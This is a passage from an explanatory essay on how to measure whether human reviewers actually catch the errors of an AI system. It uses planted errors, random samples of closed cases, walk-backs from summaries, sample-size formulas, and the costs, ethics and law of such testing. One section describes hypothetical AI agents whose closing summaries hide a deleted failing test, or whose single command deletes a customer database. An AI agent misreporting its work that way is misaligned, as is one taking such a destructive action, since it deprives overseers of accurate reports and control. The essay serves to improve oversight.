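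Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who meet threats only through TIP may assume that a bag is safe once the system tells them that the suspicious item isn't a test. Similarly, a benefits reviewer could drop a sound objection after learning that the error wasn't planted. The software should therefore reveal planted errors only after she has entered her final decision, and it should never close her objection just because the recommendation wasn't a test.

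An office that wants the remedy should plant errors permanently, at a low and steady rate, so that it measures its reviewers under their normal working conditions. To find out whether the remedy helps, it could randomly assign some teams to receive planted errors and others to receive none for several months. An expert panel would then check a random sample of ordinary claims from both groups, without knowing which team handled them, and count the genuine errors reviewers caught and the right recommendations they overrode.

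## Searching for unresolved cases that a summary leaves out

Like the other tests so far, planted errors don't measure coverage, because they use only claims that reviewers receive. Managers see the 9,000 claims in the closed pile only as totals in a monthly report. Some of these claims are still unresolved, but the system counts them as settled or merges them into a total.

A case can disappear in three ways. The system may close it wrongly. For example, a claimant writes that she has moved and that her disability supplement has stopped, but the system only updates her address and marks the letter as dealt with. The system may also group a case under a category that doesn't fit, for example by counting a man who has received no money since March as one of 310 "late payments". Or it may never send the case to a reviewer, because nothing in the file triggers the rule for referring claims.

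Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* that tests on the referred claims can't find any of these cases, or even limit how many there are. Suppose reviewers in two offices receive the same 1,000 claims, but the system has properly settled all 9,000 closed claims in one office and left all 9,000 unresolved in the other. Every test on the referred claims gives the same results in both offices. A method that gives a correct upper limit 95 per cent of the time, whatever the closed claims contain, must therefore nearly always give a limit of 9,000. Getting a lower limit requires someone to examine closed claims.

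### The rule that sends cases to reviewers

Many offices would have the system send reviewers the cases in which its confidence seems low. The number of cases sent can depend on technical settings that reviewers don't see.

In *Beyond Accuracy* (unrelated to the study of language-model overseers with the same title), Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions that British MPs had asked the prime minister into 21 policy topics. She compared eight reasonable setups, which varied in features such as whether the prompt included worked examples or asked for step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy against human coders' labels was similar for all eight, from 68.2 to 70.3 per cent. Yorke then applied a hypothetical rule that flagged an answer for human review if its confidence score was below 0.99. The share of answers flagged ranged from 0.9 to 41.0 per cent, depending on the setup.

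The published figures allow a rough calculation of how many errors would have reached a reviewer under two of the setups:

| | Default setup | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all questions | 69.6% | 68.5% |
| Flagged for review | 36.0% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy on unflagged questions | 83.6% | 68.7% |
| Share of errors that reviewers would see | about 65% | under 2% |

If the benefits office applied such a rule to 10,000 claims, changing the prompt could cut the number sent to reviewers from 3,600 to 90, even though the written policy would still be "a person reviews uncertain cases".

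The size of this effect is partly due to how Yorke extracted the scores. When the model reasoned before answering, the procedure could take a score from the middle of the reasoning, and that score may be a poor guide to the final label. The test also involved no reviewers, so the last row of the table shows only which errors they would have had a chance to catch. But an office could easily buy a system with a similar flaw without knowing it.

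Sending a human reviewer the cases on which several versions of the system disagree has a different weakness, because it misses errors that all the versions share. In Yorke's experiment, all eight setups agreed with each other but not with the human coders on 191 questions. A reviewer who received only the disagreements between setups would never have seen these. Some may be the coders' mistakes, but a person would have to look at them to tell.

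### The elusion test

Lawyers have a test for what they leave unread. In a lawsuit, each side may have to hand over every relevant document from a collection of millions, and software decides which ones people read. The rest form the "null set", and the share of it that is relevant is called elusion. In the benefits office, the null set is the closed pile, and the test would work like this:

1. Software draws 300 claims at random from the complete list of 9,000.
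2. It removes the system's label and summary, and mixes the claims with others that reviewers have already handled.
3. Two assessors separately read each raw file and decide whether anything the claimant raised was still open on the day the system closed the claim.
4. A third assessor settles their disagreements.
5. The tester multiplies the share of unresolved claims by the size of the pile.

The mixing in the second step matters because assessors will expect to find nothing if they know that the system closed every claim they are reviewing.

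Suppose the assessors find 3 unresolved claims among the 300. That is 1 per cent, which suggests about 90 unresolved claims in the whole pile, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 19 to 260. The tester should calculate the interval with the exact binomial method, which includes every true rate that could reasonably have produced 3 in 300. The usual shortcut based on the bell curve works badly for rare events, and here it gives a range of minus 11 to 191.

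Suppose reviewers also found 40 unresolved claims among the 1,000 that the system sent them. The office then finds 40 of about 130, or 31 per cent, a share that lawyers call recall. If the pile actually holds 19 unresolved claims, recall is 68 per cent, and if it holds 260, recall is 13 per cent. The office can be fairly confident that it misses many unresolved claims, but it can't tell whether it misses a third of them or most of them.

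Even if a random sample of 300 claims contains no unresolved ones, up to about 90 could remain in the pile. If a share p of the pile is unresolved, the chance that all 300 sampled claims are properly settled is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 1 per cent. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which says that after n settled cases with no unresolved ones, the true rate could still be as high as 3/n.

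To lower that ceiling enough to rule out even 10 unresolved claims, the assessors would need to read about 2,300 files and find no such claims. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that any audit, even one that chooses each file based on the previous ones, needs a sample that grows in proportion to the size of the pile divided by the number of missed cases to be ruled out.

Assessors' errors also matter more than usual because unresolved claims are so rare. If assessors wrongly mark 1 per cent of properly settled claims as unresolved, they will report about 3 in 300 even if none are unresolved. It is therefore worthwhile to recheck every claim they mark as unresolved. Rechecking won't find the ones they missed, so the estimate may still be too low.

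A Stanford project did something close to this with court cases. In *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues randomly sampled 100 debt cases in which a Californian court had ruled for a debt-buying company after the debtor failed to respond. Three law students independently checked each file against the legal requirements, and the majority decided whether it met them. The files averaged about 55 pages and took 14 minutes each to check.

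Four of the 100 judgments (95 per cent confidence interval about 1 to 10 per cent) should never have been granted, for reasons such as the debt being too old or essential evidence being missing. Another four were for too much money, and 37 cases contained errors that the company should have corrected first. Court staff made these decisions, so the figures are not evidence about AI, but they show that a sample of only 100 closed cases can reveal a serious problem.

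### How lawyers came to use it

The test addresses a long-known problem: searchers badly overestimate how much they have found. In a 1985 study, Blair and Maron asked lawyers and paralegals to search a collection of documents about a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75 per cent of the relevant ones. On average, they had found 20 per cent. Of the documents they retrieved, 79 per cent were relevant, and Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, suggest that people tend to take a high proportion of good results as a sign that little is missing. Benefits reviewers who find that most referred claims did need attention could likewise wrongly conclude that few such claims were missed.

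The information scientist Herbert Roitblat published a pass-or-fail version of the elusion test in 2007. As he explains in *An Elusive Dialogue on Legal Search* (2012), on the legal blog e-Discovery Team, the tester first chooses the highest acceptable rate of missed documents. A formula then gives the sample size, and the search passes only if the sample contains no relevant documents. For a limit of 1 per cent, the sample would be about 300 documents.

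Treating a single unresolved claim in the sample as failure is a rule that is easy to explain in court, but it fails many good searches. If only 27 of the office's 9,000 closed claims were unresolved, well under the limit of 90, a sample of 300 would still contain at least one of them 59 per cent of the time. The office would often have to explain a failure when its closed claims were acceptable. Reporting an estimate of how many claims are unresolved, with its interval, may be better.

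Early users also favoured random samples of 2,399 documents, which give a margin of error of 2 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) calls this "an odd fixation on the number 2399". *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) objects that quoting such margins makes a plain fact sound impressive, when "a random sample of size 2,400" would be clearer. The margin is also nearly useless for rare cases, because it assumes the worst case, in which half of the documents are relevant. Two percentage points of the office's closed pile would be 180 claims, twice the number the office is trying to estimate.

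In 2018, a federal judge in Chicago applied the test to a keyword search that didn't use AI. According to Innovative Driven's *Court Holds that Math Matters for eDiscovery Keyword Search* (2018), he required the party that ran the search to sample the documents that contained none of the keywords. The benefits office can test any filter the same way, including a simple rule that closes claims below a certain amount.

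### Why a low rate can reassure too much

A search for rare cases can have a low elusion rate and still have low recall. The lawyer who writes the e-Discovery Team blog searched 699,082 documents. A random sample of 1,507 taken before the search contained 2 relevant documents. A sample of 1,065 taken afterwards from the documents the search had rejected contained 1, an elusion rate of less than 0.1 per cent. Roitblat pointed out that this was only slightly lower than the share of relevant documents before the search, which implied that the search had found only about 28 per cent of them.

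That estimate is very shaky because it rests on three documents, and Roitblat noted that the two rates did not differ significantly. William Webber, another information scientist, commented that random sampling can rarely give a reassuring limit for very rare events, and that a useful limit here would have needed a sample of about 100,000. The blog's author replied that the law requires reasonable effort, not certainty. His reply was reasonable for his own purpose, since he had decided beforehand that the search would fail if the sample contained any highly relevant document, and it contained none.

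The current dispute is about cases that reviewers see and wrongly reject. A sample of only the unread documents, known as the null set, misses these. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article for e-discovery specialists, gives an invented example in which recall looks like 76 per cent when the tester samples only the unread documents, but drops to 37 per cent when the tester also samples the documents that reviewers had read and sorted.

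The benefits office can do the same by sampling all three groups:

| Group of claims | Claims | Claims checked | Unresolved | Estimate for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers marked as unresolved | 40 | 40 | 36 | 36 |
| Reviewers marked as settled | 960 | 240 | 5 | 20 |
| Closed by the system | 9,000 | 300 | 3 | 90 |

Reviewers found 36 of about 146 unresolved claims, or 25 per cent, not the 31 per cent estimated from the closed pile alone. The difference is small because these reviewers are fairly accurate. It would be much larger if they often failed to recognise unresolved claims when they read them.

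Real reviews can go badly wrong in this way. ACEDS reports a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave in which a tool's own elusion sample gave a recall of 100 per cent. Recall was 64 per cent when an expert judged a random sample of the whole collection without knowing how the tool and reviewers had sorted it. The elusion sample had turned up no relevant documents among those the tool discarded, but the people working with the tool had wrongly rejected relevant ones. The article's writer advises plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter tests, but courts have begun to agree with him. In April 2025, the judge in a lawsuit over insulin prices rejected a defendant's plan to rely on an elusion sample and ordered sampling from the full collection.

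EDRM's *FOMO and eDiscovery* (2019) argues that when a company has to hand over documents, once a well-trained system has found 80 per cent of the relevant ones, the rest are very unlikely to contain any important fact. This seems plausible for a lawsuit, in which many emails may record the same event and a party needs only one of them. It doesn't apply to benefits claims, because if the office finds 80 per cent of the unresolved claims, the other 20 per cent belong to different people, who aren't helped by the office finding someone else's claim.

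Lawyers have also argued about whether each review needs its own measurement or a good record elsewhere is enough. Roitblat favours measuring each one, because a method may perform differently in practice than it did in the laboratory. The benefits office should likewise be wary of a supplier that cites its accuracy at another agency instead of testing a sample of the office's own cases.

If the office changes the system because of what it finds, it needs a new sample. Suppose it reads the 3 unresolved claims, notices that all of them involve letters with two requests, and rewrites the referral rule to catch such letters. The new rule will catch all 3 because it was written with them in mind, so the office can't use the old sample to show that the rule works. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari point out that even knowing only that a system passed or failed can influence its redesign.

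### Random and targeted samples

An office can find unresolved claims faster by looking where they are likely to be, among complaints, reopened claims and claimants who phone repeatedly, than by sampling at random. In a patent dispute between two companies, Deal Genius and O2COOL, a random sample of 2,397 documents from the null set (those the original search had not returned) contained 2 relevant ones. According to the law firm Sidley, O2COOL then asked for a specific search of the null set, which found 28 documents, all of them relevant. The special master (Favro, in *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute Re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms*) ordered a second search and a report on how many documents it matched.

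The low rate in the random sample is compatible with the success of the search. Two in 2,397 is about one in 1,200, and at that rate 100,000 documents would still include about 80 relevant ones. The search found some of them but could not show how many were left.

Targeted samples can't support an estimate for the whole pile because the reason for choosing a claim is connected with whether it is unresolved. Suppose the office reads all 60 closed claims that drew complaints and finds 24 unresolved. Applying that 40 per cent to the pile would give 3,600 unresolved claims, which is much too high because people complain when something has gone wrong. A low number of complaints can also make the problem look smaller than it is, since many people never contest a decision. Worledge and colleagues note that fewer than 9 per cent of defendants in Californian debt cases respond at all.

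The office can combine the two methods if it counts each group separately. It reads all 60 complaints, finds 24 unresolved claims and reopens those cases. It then draws 300 of the other 8,940 claims at random and finds 2 unresolved, which suggests about 60 in that group. Adding this estimate to the exact count of 24 gives a total of about 84. The tester has to finalize the list of complaints before drawing the random sample. Otherwise, what the assessors find in a claim could change which group it is counted in.

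### Walking back from a summary to the cases

Managers, and often reviewers, read about closed claims in sentences such as "412 claims closed because the claimant did not reply". A walk-back test starts from one of these sentences and checks whether a reviewer can get from it to the cases:

1. The tester picks a sentence from the summary at random.
2. The reviewer asks the software for every claim that the sentence counts.
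3. She reads a random 40 of them in the raw files, without the system's notes, and names those that don't fit.
4. An independent panel has already read the same 40, and the tester compares her answers with the panel's.

An office can fail at the second step if its software can't list the 412 claims. Without that list, even skilled reviewers can't check the sentence.

Suppose the panel finds that 6 of the 40 don't fit. Some claimants replied by post and the scanned letter went to another file, while others replied that they didn't understand the question. That suggests about 62 misplaced claims among the 412, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 25 to 120. The reviewer identifies 4 of the 6 as misplaced, but also wrongly flags one claim that does fit. The office should report both the estimate of misplaced claims, which measures the summary's accuracy, and the reviewer's score,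 which measures how well the reviewer finds its errors.

The walk-back test can only find cases included in the summary's counts. To find cases the summary omits, the tester has to draw random cases from the files and look for each one in the summary. This also gives a better estimate of the overall error rate, because drawing sentences gives one that covers 12 claims the same weight as one that covers 3,000.

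Yorke's experiment shows how a summary can hide errors in a small category. Human coders had labelled 60 of the questions in her sample "Public Lands". The eight setups gave these questions 480 labels in total, and 440 were for other topics, most often "International Affairs" or "Government Operations". Accuracy on this topic was therefore about 8 per cent, compared with around 70 per cent overall. In the totals, a small topic would have looked even smaller and two large ones slightly larger, with nothing to suggest a mistake. The five most common topics were the same in every setup, so a check of the main findings would have missed the errors.

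Some of the questions had more than one reasonable label. An MP's question about a women's refuge that was running out of money concerned both crime and social welfare, and the setups split five to three between those topics. A category system that allows one label per case will lose part of such a question even if it makes no mistakes. It would also lose part of what the benefits claimant wrote about her address and her supplement.

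This problem arises on a large scale in public consultations. The UK government has been developing a tool called Consult, which extracts themes from the responses and shows them to policymakers on a dashboard. To measure what such a tool leaves out, a tester could draw 200 responses at random and have people list the points in each one before seeing the themes. If they list 500 points and 45 have no matching theme, the omission rate is 9 per cent. The tester should also read those 45, because a point that only one person makes may be trivial or may be an engineer's warning that a proposed bridge would flood.

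An omission can also happen before a system writes anything. Many systems answer questions about a large archive by retrieving a few passages and giving only those to a language model, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. If the search misses the employer's letter, the model cannot mention it, and checking the answer against the passages it cites won't reveal the gap. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari suggest testing the search by sampling passages it did not return and asking whether any contained evidence that the answer needed. Nearly all the passages left out will be irrelevant, so the share of needed passages that the search found is more informative than the share of the archive that it wrongly left out.

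Losses at successive stages compound. Grossman and Cormack give the example of a keyword search, a software filter and a human review, each of which finds 70 per cent of the relevant documents that reach it. Each stage might seem acceptable to the team that runs it, but together they find 34 per cent of the relevant documents (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7).

### AI agents and their condensed records

An agent that works for hours can take hundreds of actions, such as opening files, running commands and editing code. Its user mostly reads a plan, test results and a closing summary, much like a manager who reads the benefits office's monthly report.

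*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 software developers who regularly used agents. They rarely watched an agent while it worked, and most looked at its reasoning only when they had a particular cause. When reviewing the result, many relied on shortcuts, such as treating the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, taking passing tests as proof that the code was right, and skimming summaries of the changes. One developer looked at the plan and the end result and said he did not care what happened in between. Another read and approved every line because colleagues relied on him to know how the code worked.

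Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness, and reading everything does seem impractical. The interviews date from July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers also gave their agents fairly small tasks, which makes skimming less risky. The shortcuts would probably miss more in longer work.

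Each shortcut leaves out a different kind of unresolved case. A plan can't show where the agent departed from it, and test results can't reveal a fault that no test covers. One developer gave the same task to two agents and trusted the answer more if they agreed. That helps if the agents make different mistakes, but they may make the same ones. On 191 questions, all of Yorke's setups agreed with each other but not with the human coders. Her setups all used one model, so two agents built on different models might do better.

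*Atria Dawn* (2026), a report by the developers of the AI model of that name, describes how 56 people used agents to build it. People made the final choice in 85.5 per cent of decisions about methods and 93.4 per cent of those about goals. But over four weeks, the median number of agent actions for each human prompt rose from 11.0 to 28.5. The report acknowledges that each decision now rests on a longer chain of work than one person can inspect closely.

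Like an approval log, the 85.5 per cent figure doesn't show what the person knew when choosing, or which options the agent never mentioned. In the most common pattern, which accounted for 55.4 per cent of decisions about methods, the agent proposed and the person selected. The figures come from participants' own accounts of one project. They are good evidence that people kept the authority to decide, but little evidence of whether those people would have noticed a mistake in a later step.

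Suppose a developer sends 40 prompts a day and has time to inspect 100 of the agent's actions. If the agent takes 11 actions per prompt, she can inspect 23 per cent of its 440 actions. If it takes 28.5 actions per prompt, she can inspect 9 per cent of its 1,140 actions, although she works just as hard and makes just as many decisions.

A tester can use two tests to find unresolved cases that a summary leaves out. In a walk-back, she takes a sentence from the closing summary, such as "updated the tests to match the new design", and finds every change it covers. If one of those changes deleted a failing test, the sentence has hidden an unresolved problem among routine changes. In an elusion test, software randomly samples actions from the complete log, excluding those the summary describes, and a colleague who hasn't read the summary decides whether any of them needed a person's attention.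 The log has to come from the software that runs the agent, because a log written by the agent would be another summary.

Random sampling is a poor defence against a single disastrous action. If one of the day's 1,140 commands deletes a customer database, a random sample of 100 has only a 9 per cent chance of including it, and the review would happen after the deletion. Commands that could do irreversible damage need a rule that holds every one for approval. Reviewers can then use random samples to estimate how often dangerous commands get past the rule.

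## What the tests cost and what can go wrong with them

Testing oversight takes time from experienced staff who could be deciding claims instead. To estimate how much, assume that ordinary review in the benefits office takes 12 minutes a claim, or 200 hours a month for 1,000 claims, and that deciding a claim from the raw file without the system takes 30 minutes. A blind-first or withheld claim then needs an extra 18 minutes. Assume also that a planted error takes an hour to prepare, on top of the usual 12 minutes to review it. A month of tests might look like this:

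| Test | Claims | Extra time per claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind-first review | 50 | 18 minutes | 15 hours |
| Withholding | 50 | 18 minutes | 15 hours |
| Planted errors | 80 | 72 minutes | 96 hours |
| Sample of the closed pile | 300 | 30 minutes | 150 hours |
| All tests | | | 276 hours |

The tests take longer than the review itself, even though this time budget includes only one reader for each closed claim and nobody to work out reference answers for the 100 blind-first and withheld claims. A second reader for each closed claim and two experts for each reference answer would add 250 hours.

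Without the system, staff would spend 500 hours on the 1,000 referred claims. Review and testing together take 476 hours, so the office would save only 24 hours on those claims. But the system also closes 9,000 claims that would otherwise take staff 4,500 hours. The tests take about 5.5 per cent of the 5,000 hours that staff would need to process all the claims by hand.

The assumed times are similar to some published ones. The law students who checked Californian debt judgments took 14 minutes for a file of about 55 pages. At that pace, one reader would need 70 hours for 300 closed claims. But the students were checking a fixed list of legal requirements, which is probably quicker than looking for anything unresolved. The physicians in the first trial by Qazi and colleagues had 12.5 minutes per case, and the freelancers in the study by Recchia and colleagues researched each question for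 about 20 minutes. The office should time its own staff on a few dozen files before it sets a budget.

British universities and colleges met a similar problem in a trial of AI marking tools run by Jisc, a technology body for the education sector. According to Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking ‘complex’, trial finds* (2026), Jisc found that proper oversight might not save academics any time, and worried that they would just glance at the student's work and the AI's feedback before clicking "next". Jisc attributed this to the tools' purpose rather than to laziness, because people expected to be able to trust tools meant to reduce their workload. The article gives no marking times, but the benefits office can expect the same pressure on its tests.

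### How many errors a test needs

To estimate a catch rate p to within a margin m, with 95 per cent confidence, the tester needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

planted errors. If reviewers catch around 80 per cent, estimating the rate to within 5 percentage points takes 246 errors. That is three months' supply at 80 a month, and about 295 hours of work.

Comparing two periods takes a different formula. For a fall from p₁ to p₂, the number of errors needed in each period is about

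n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 0.84 gives the tester an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall if it is real. Detecting a fall from 80 to 60 per cent takes about 80 errors in each period, but detecting a fall from 80 to 70 per cent takes about 290. With the monthly budget, the tester would therefore detect a sharp fall but could easily miss a gradual decline.

Individual scores are much less reliable, so the office can judge a team over several months but rarely one reviewer in a week. If the office has eight reviewers, each sees ten planted errors a month, or two or three a week. If a reviewer catches 8 out of 10, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their catch rate is about 49 to 94 per cent. A colleague who catches 60 per cent in the long run would score at least 8 out of 10 about 17 per cent of the time. Collecting 80 errors for one reviewer would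 take eight months, and by then the system would probably have changed.

Planting more errors each month would speed up the test but distort the results more, because of the prevalence effect. Even planting 80 a month raises the share of wrong recommendations from 5 to about 13 per cent. Planting 20 a month would raise it only to about 7 per cent, but the office would need a year to collect 246 planted errors.

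Showing copies of the same error to several reviewers saves time. If four people each review a copy, four results take 108 minutes instead of 288. But 80 results then come from only 20 different errors, and if those happen to be easy to catch, the catch rate will be too high.

### Checking what matters most

An office that can't check everything has to choose. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, treat this as a problem of buying information. An AI system assesses every factor in a decision cheaply, and a person can assess a few of them more accurately at a higher cost. The aim is to pick the factors for which the person's assessment would most improve the final prediction. In the simplest version of their model, the value of asking a person about one factor is

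value = weight² × remaining variance

The weight is how strongly the outcome depends on what the person adds. The remaining variance is the variance in the person's assessment that the AI's assessments can't predict.

Suppose a claimant's savings have a weight of 0.9, but the system reads bank statements so well that the remaining variance is only 0.02. The value of checking the savings is then about 0.016. Household size has a remaining variance of 0.40 but a weight of only 0.2, which also gives 0.016. The correspondence has a weight of 0.6 and a remaining variance of 0.30, so the value of checking it is 0.108. The reviewer should therefore read the correspondence first, although savings matter more to the decision and household size is less certain.

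Tan and colleagues tried the method on about 3,400 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They had language models score each paper on ten aspects, such as rigour and originality, and used those scores to predict the average mark that human reviewers gave. The typical error was about 0.7 points, and it fell below 0.55 when they added human assessments of one well-chosen aspect. With two of the three language models, human assessments of two or three aspects usually predicted the mark as well as human assessments of all ten. It worked less well to choose aspects by how much people and the AI were likely to disagree, because they can disagree about something that hardly affects the mark.

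This doesn't mean that reviewers could do their job in 20 or 30 per cent of the time. A language model extracted the human assessments from finished reviews, so the reviewers had presumably read the whole paper before judging any aspect of it. A caseworker assessing only the correspondence must still find it in a forty-page file. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment only approximates how such a system would work in practice. The experiment also predicts what reviewers thought of the papers, which may differ from how good the papers were.

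Another weakness of the method in the benefits office is that it starts from a fixed list of factors. If the list omits whether an employer reported the same wages twice, the method will never prompt anyone to check. The office could use the method to direct most of its review time and still have someone read a random sample of claims in full. Those readings would also show when the weights had gone out of date.

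The same reasoning can reduce the number of closed claims the office needs to sample. Suppose 1,000 of the 9,000 closed claims include a letter that arrived late in the process, and the office suspects that 6 per cent of these are unresolved, compared with under 0.4 per cent of the rest. If it samples the two groups separately and reads a larger share of the late-letter claims, about 200 files give the same precision as 300 drawn from the whole pile, and reading them takes 50 fewer hours. A wrong guess about the percentages would make the estimate less precise but wouldn't bias it, as long as the office samples randomly within each group.

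### Checklists, experiments and when to repeat them

Regulators face the same cost problem because they have thousands of offices to inspect. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Markus Langer, Veronika Lazar and Kevin Baum describe two approaches. An auditor with a checklist would ask whether someone has told the reviewers about automation bias, whether they have had adequate training, and whether the system has a stop button. An empirical test would have reviewers oversee the system for a set period and measure whether they detect its errors and override them correctly.

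A checklist is cheap and its results are easy to compare between offices, but an office could tick every box while its reviewers miss most errors. A longer list doesn't solve this, because it could always include more detail, such as the maximum length of a shift. Empirical tests measure what the law is meant to achieve, but a result from one setting may not apply to another. For example, a person watching an autonomous vehicle needs to stay alert for hours, while someone reviewing job applications may need training in ethics.

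Langer, Lazar and Baum also worry that without clear standards, small businesses with no compliance department may be unsure whether they are obeying the law and give up on AI. Other organisations, they fear, could defend almost any arrangement after the fact as the best possible. Some requirements, such as fairness, have no agreed right answer to test against. Fairness has several definitions, and no system can satisfy them all at once.

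The paper suggests combining the approaches, for example by adding an empirical test when a checklist gives unclear results. This would save money, but the benefits office's checklist could give a clear result and still be wrong about its reviewers. It seems better to use checklists to find offices that plainly fail, and to test a random selection of those that pass. The paper is a short position paper and doesn't compare the approaches' costs or results.

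It also leaves open how often to repeat a test, and whether a system update or a change of staff should trigger one. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements*, the later version, still lists this as an unresolved difficulty. If the supplier updates the system every month, and collecting a large enough sample to measure the catch rate precisely takes three months, the result combines several versions of the system, most of which the office no longer uses.

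The office can get round this by keeping a few hundred old claims with reference answers and running each new version of the system on them. This takes almost no staff time and shows which recommendations have changed. If a new kind of error appears, the office can plant a few examples of it. It can run the full set of tests after a major update, a change in benefit law, a large turnover of staff or a serious mistake. It should also run them at a fixed interval, since reviewers' habits can change when nothing else does.

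Even automatically scored tests take time. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that testing one new model typically takes at least one or two weeks, partly because people have to check suspicious results by hand.

### Recognised tests and escaped errors

Reviewers may recognise a planted error without checking the file. The wording may look slightly odd, or the altered figure may be suspiciously round. If they recognise a share r of the planted errors this way and catch a share c of the others, the test shows

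measured catch rate = r + (1 − r) × c

If reviewers recognise 30 per cent of the errors and catch half of the rest, the office will record a catch rate of 65 per cent instead of 50.

To guard against this, the tester can mix 40 planted errors with 40 real ones and ask experienced officials to say which are which. If they classify 44 of the 80 correctly, they are doing little better than guessing. But this only checks whether each error looks real. Reviewers may still work out that a claim was a test, because they talk to each other and the claim comes back into the queue after the tester restores the right recommendation. Sending the restored claim to another team would help, but it requires a second review.

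Tests can also make reviewers more careful, so an office that tests permanently never sees how they would behave without tests. It could find out by checking claims that reviewers decided before it announced any tests. But only 5 per cent of recommendations are wrong, so someone would have to read about 1,600 files, taking 800 hours, to find 80 natural errors.

A more serious failure is for a planted error to reach a claimant. At 80 a month, the office plants 960 errors a year. If reviewers catch 80 per cent of them, they approve the other 192. Software should then hold these altered claims, but if it fails once in every 100 approvals, about two people a year receive a wrong decision because of a planted error.

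The main safeguard is to keep the hold outside the reviewers' control and to compare the number of errors planted with the number reversed every day, before any payment or letter goes out. The hold also has to cover every copy of the claim, because an altered summary might already have reached a fraud database, or the supplier might use the approval to train the next version of the system. Test claims therefore need a hidden label that stays attached to the data, although any program that doesn't read the label can still treat the error as real.

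The tests also create information that would be useful to criminals. Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight arrangements can become targets for attack. In the benefits office, a fraudster who saw a list of the errors reviewers usually miss would know how to write a false claim. Few people should have access to the list, but those who train reviewers need some of the information in it.

### Test scores, staff and the law

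Once managers care about a catch rate, people will find ways to raise it. Reviewers can object more often, so the office must also report wrong overrides. The tester can also raise the rate by planting a larger share of obvious errors.

An outside tester who sets the mix of planted errors in advance has less reason to cheat. But outsiders know the work less well and may plant errors that no real system would make. Keeping scores separate from pay and promotion also reduces the incentive to cheat, although people may not try to improve if their scores have no consequences.

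Testing can damage trust between staff and managers. A reviewer who learns that her employer has been feeding her false recommendations for months may reasonably feel deceived, and may stop reporting her own mistakes. The usual remedy is to ask staff to agree to the programme beforehand. They are told that tests happen, what kinds there are and who sees the results, but not which claims are tests. Airport screeners work on this basis. Staff who know about the tests will also watch for them, but this drawback is worth accepting.

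The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers a reviewer's scores because they are information about an identifiable person. Employees may not feel free to refuse, so employers can rarely rely on their consent and usually need another legal basis. Employers must also tell staff what they collect and why, and may not keep more than that purpose requires. In Germany, an employer also needs the works council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor how staff perform.

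Reporting only team results avoids much of this. The office loses little information, because it can't measure one reviewer precisely in a month. But a team average can hide a person who approves everything unread, and in a team of three, everyone will know whose score is low. The office could agree with staff to look at individual results only under a condition set in advance, such as a reviewer missing eight obvious errors in a row.

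The tests also intrude on claimants' privacy. The assessors who sample the closed pile read 300 people's bank statements and letters, which nobody would otherwise have opened. Removing names helps a little, but an assessor often needs the personal details to tell whether a claim is still open.

### Testing on real people's claims

If the system raises accuracy from 88 to 95 per cent, withholding it from 50 claims a month leads to three or four extra wrong decisions each month. Those claimants are harmed so that the office can learn something. Medical researchers justify a similar arrangement on the grounds that nobody yet knows which treatment is better. This argument is strong when the office first buys the system, but much weaker after two years of results showing that it helps.

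The office can reply that failing to test also harms people. If reviewers let 20 wrong recommendations through each month, and tests lead to changes that reduce this to 15, five claimants a month benefit, which is more than the number harmed by withholding the system's help. However, those who benefit are not the same people as those who lost the system's help, and the office can't promise that its tests will lead to any improvement.

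Asking claimants for consent only partly solves the problem. Someone who depends on the office for rent money may be afraid to say no, and those who agree may have simpler claims than those who refuse. The office should at least tell all claimants that it tests its decisions and let them ask for a new review.

In a shadow case, a colleague works without the system but decides only a copy of the claim, which avoids most of the harm. Fifty shadow cases take 25 hours instead of 15, because the colleague's decision doesn't replace any ordinary work. Reviewers may take less care if they know a copy affects no one. If the office hides which claims are copies, reviewers will treat them as real, but the office is again deceiving its staff.

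To plant an error, the office deliberately creates a wrong recommendation about a real person. The hold should prevent it from taking effect, and the office can correct any mistake that gets through. The office can make up a payment that is a few days late, but this may not undo the harm if the claimant has meanwhile been unable to pay her rent. Wrong refusals, urgent payments and decisions that start a fraud investigation should therefore appear only in copies of old claims. This makes the test a little less realistic for some of the errors that matter most, but using live claims would put people at risk who have no say in the test.

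### When the system does better than the reviewer

So far, the tester has been able to find out the right answer, but this becomes harder when the system is more accurate than the people who check it. Suppose a claim has two possible answers, the system is right 95 per cent of the time and an expert 90 per cent, and their mistakes are unrelated. The system and the expert will disagree on 14 per cent of claims, and the system will be right in about two-thirds of those disagreements. An office that treated the expert's answers as correct would mostly record errors that the system didn't make, and would mark reviewers down for agreeing with it.

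A panel can re-examine the disagreements, seeing both sides' reasons but not which came from the system. This helps if the panel can follow the reasons, although persuasive wording may also sway it. Planted errors are more reliable. A tester who changes a correctly copied wage figure knows the new figure is wrong, even if she couldn't have judged the whole claim herself. But she can plant only mistakes she can think of, and a very capable system may make others.

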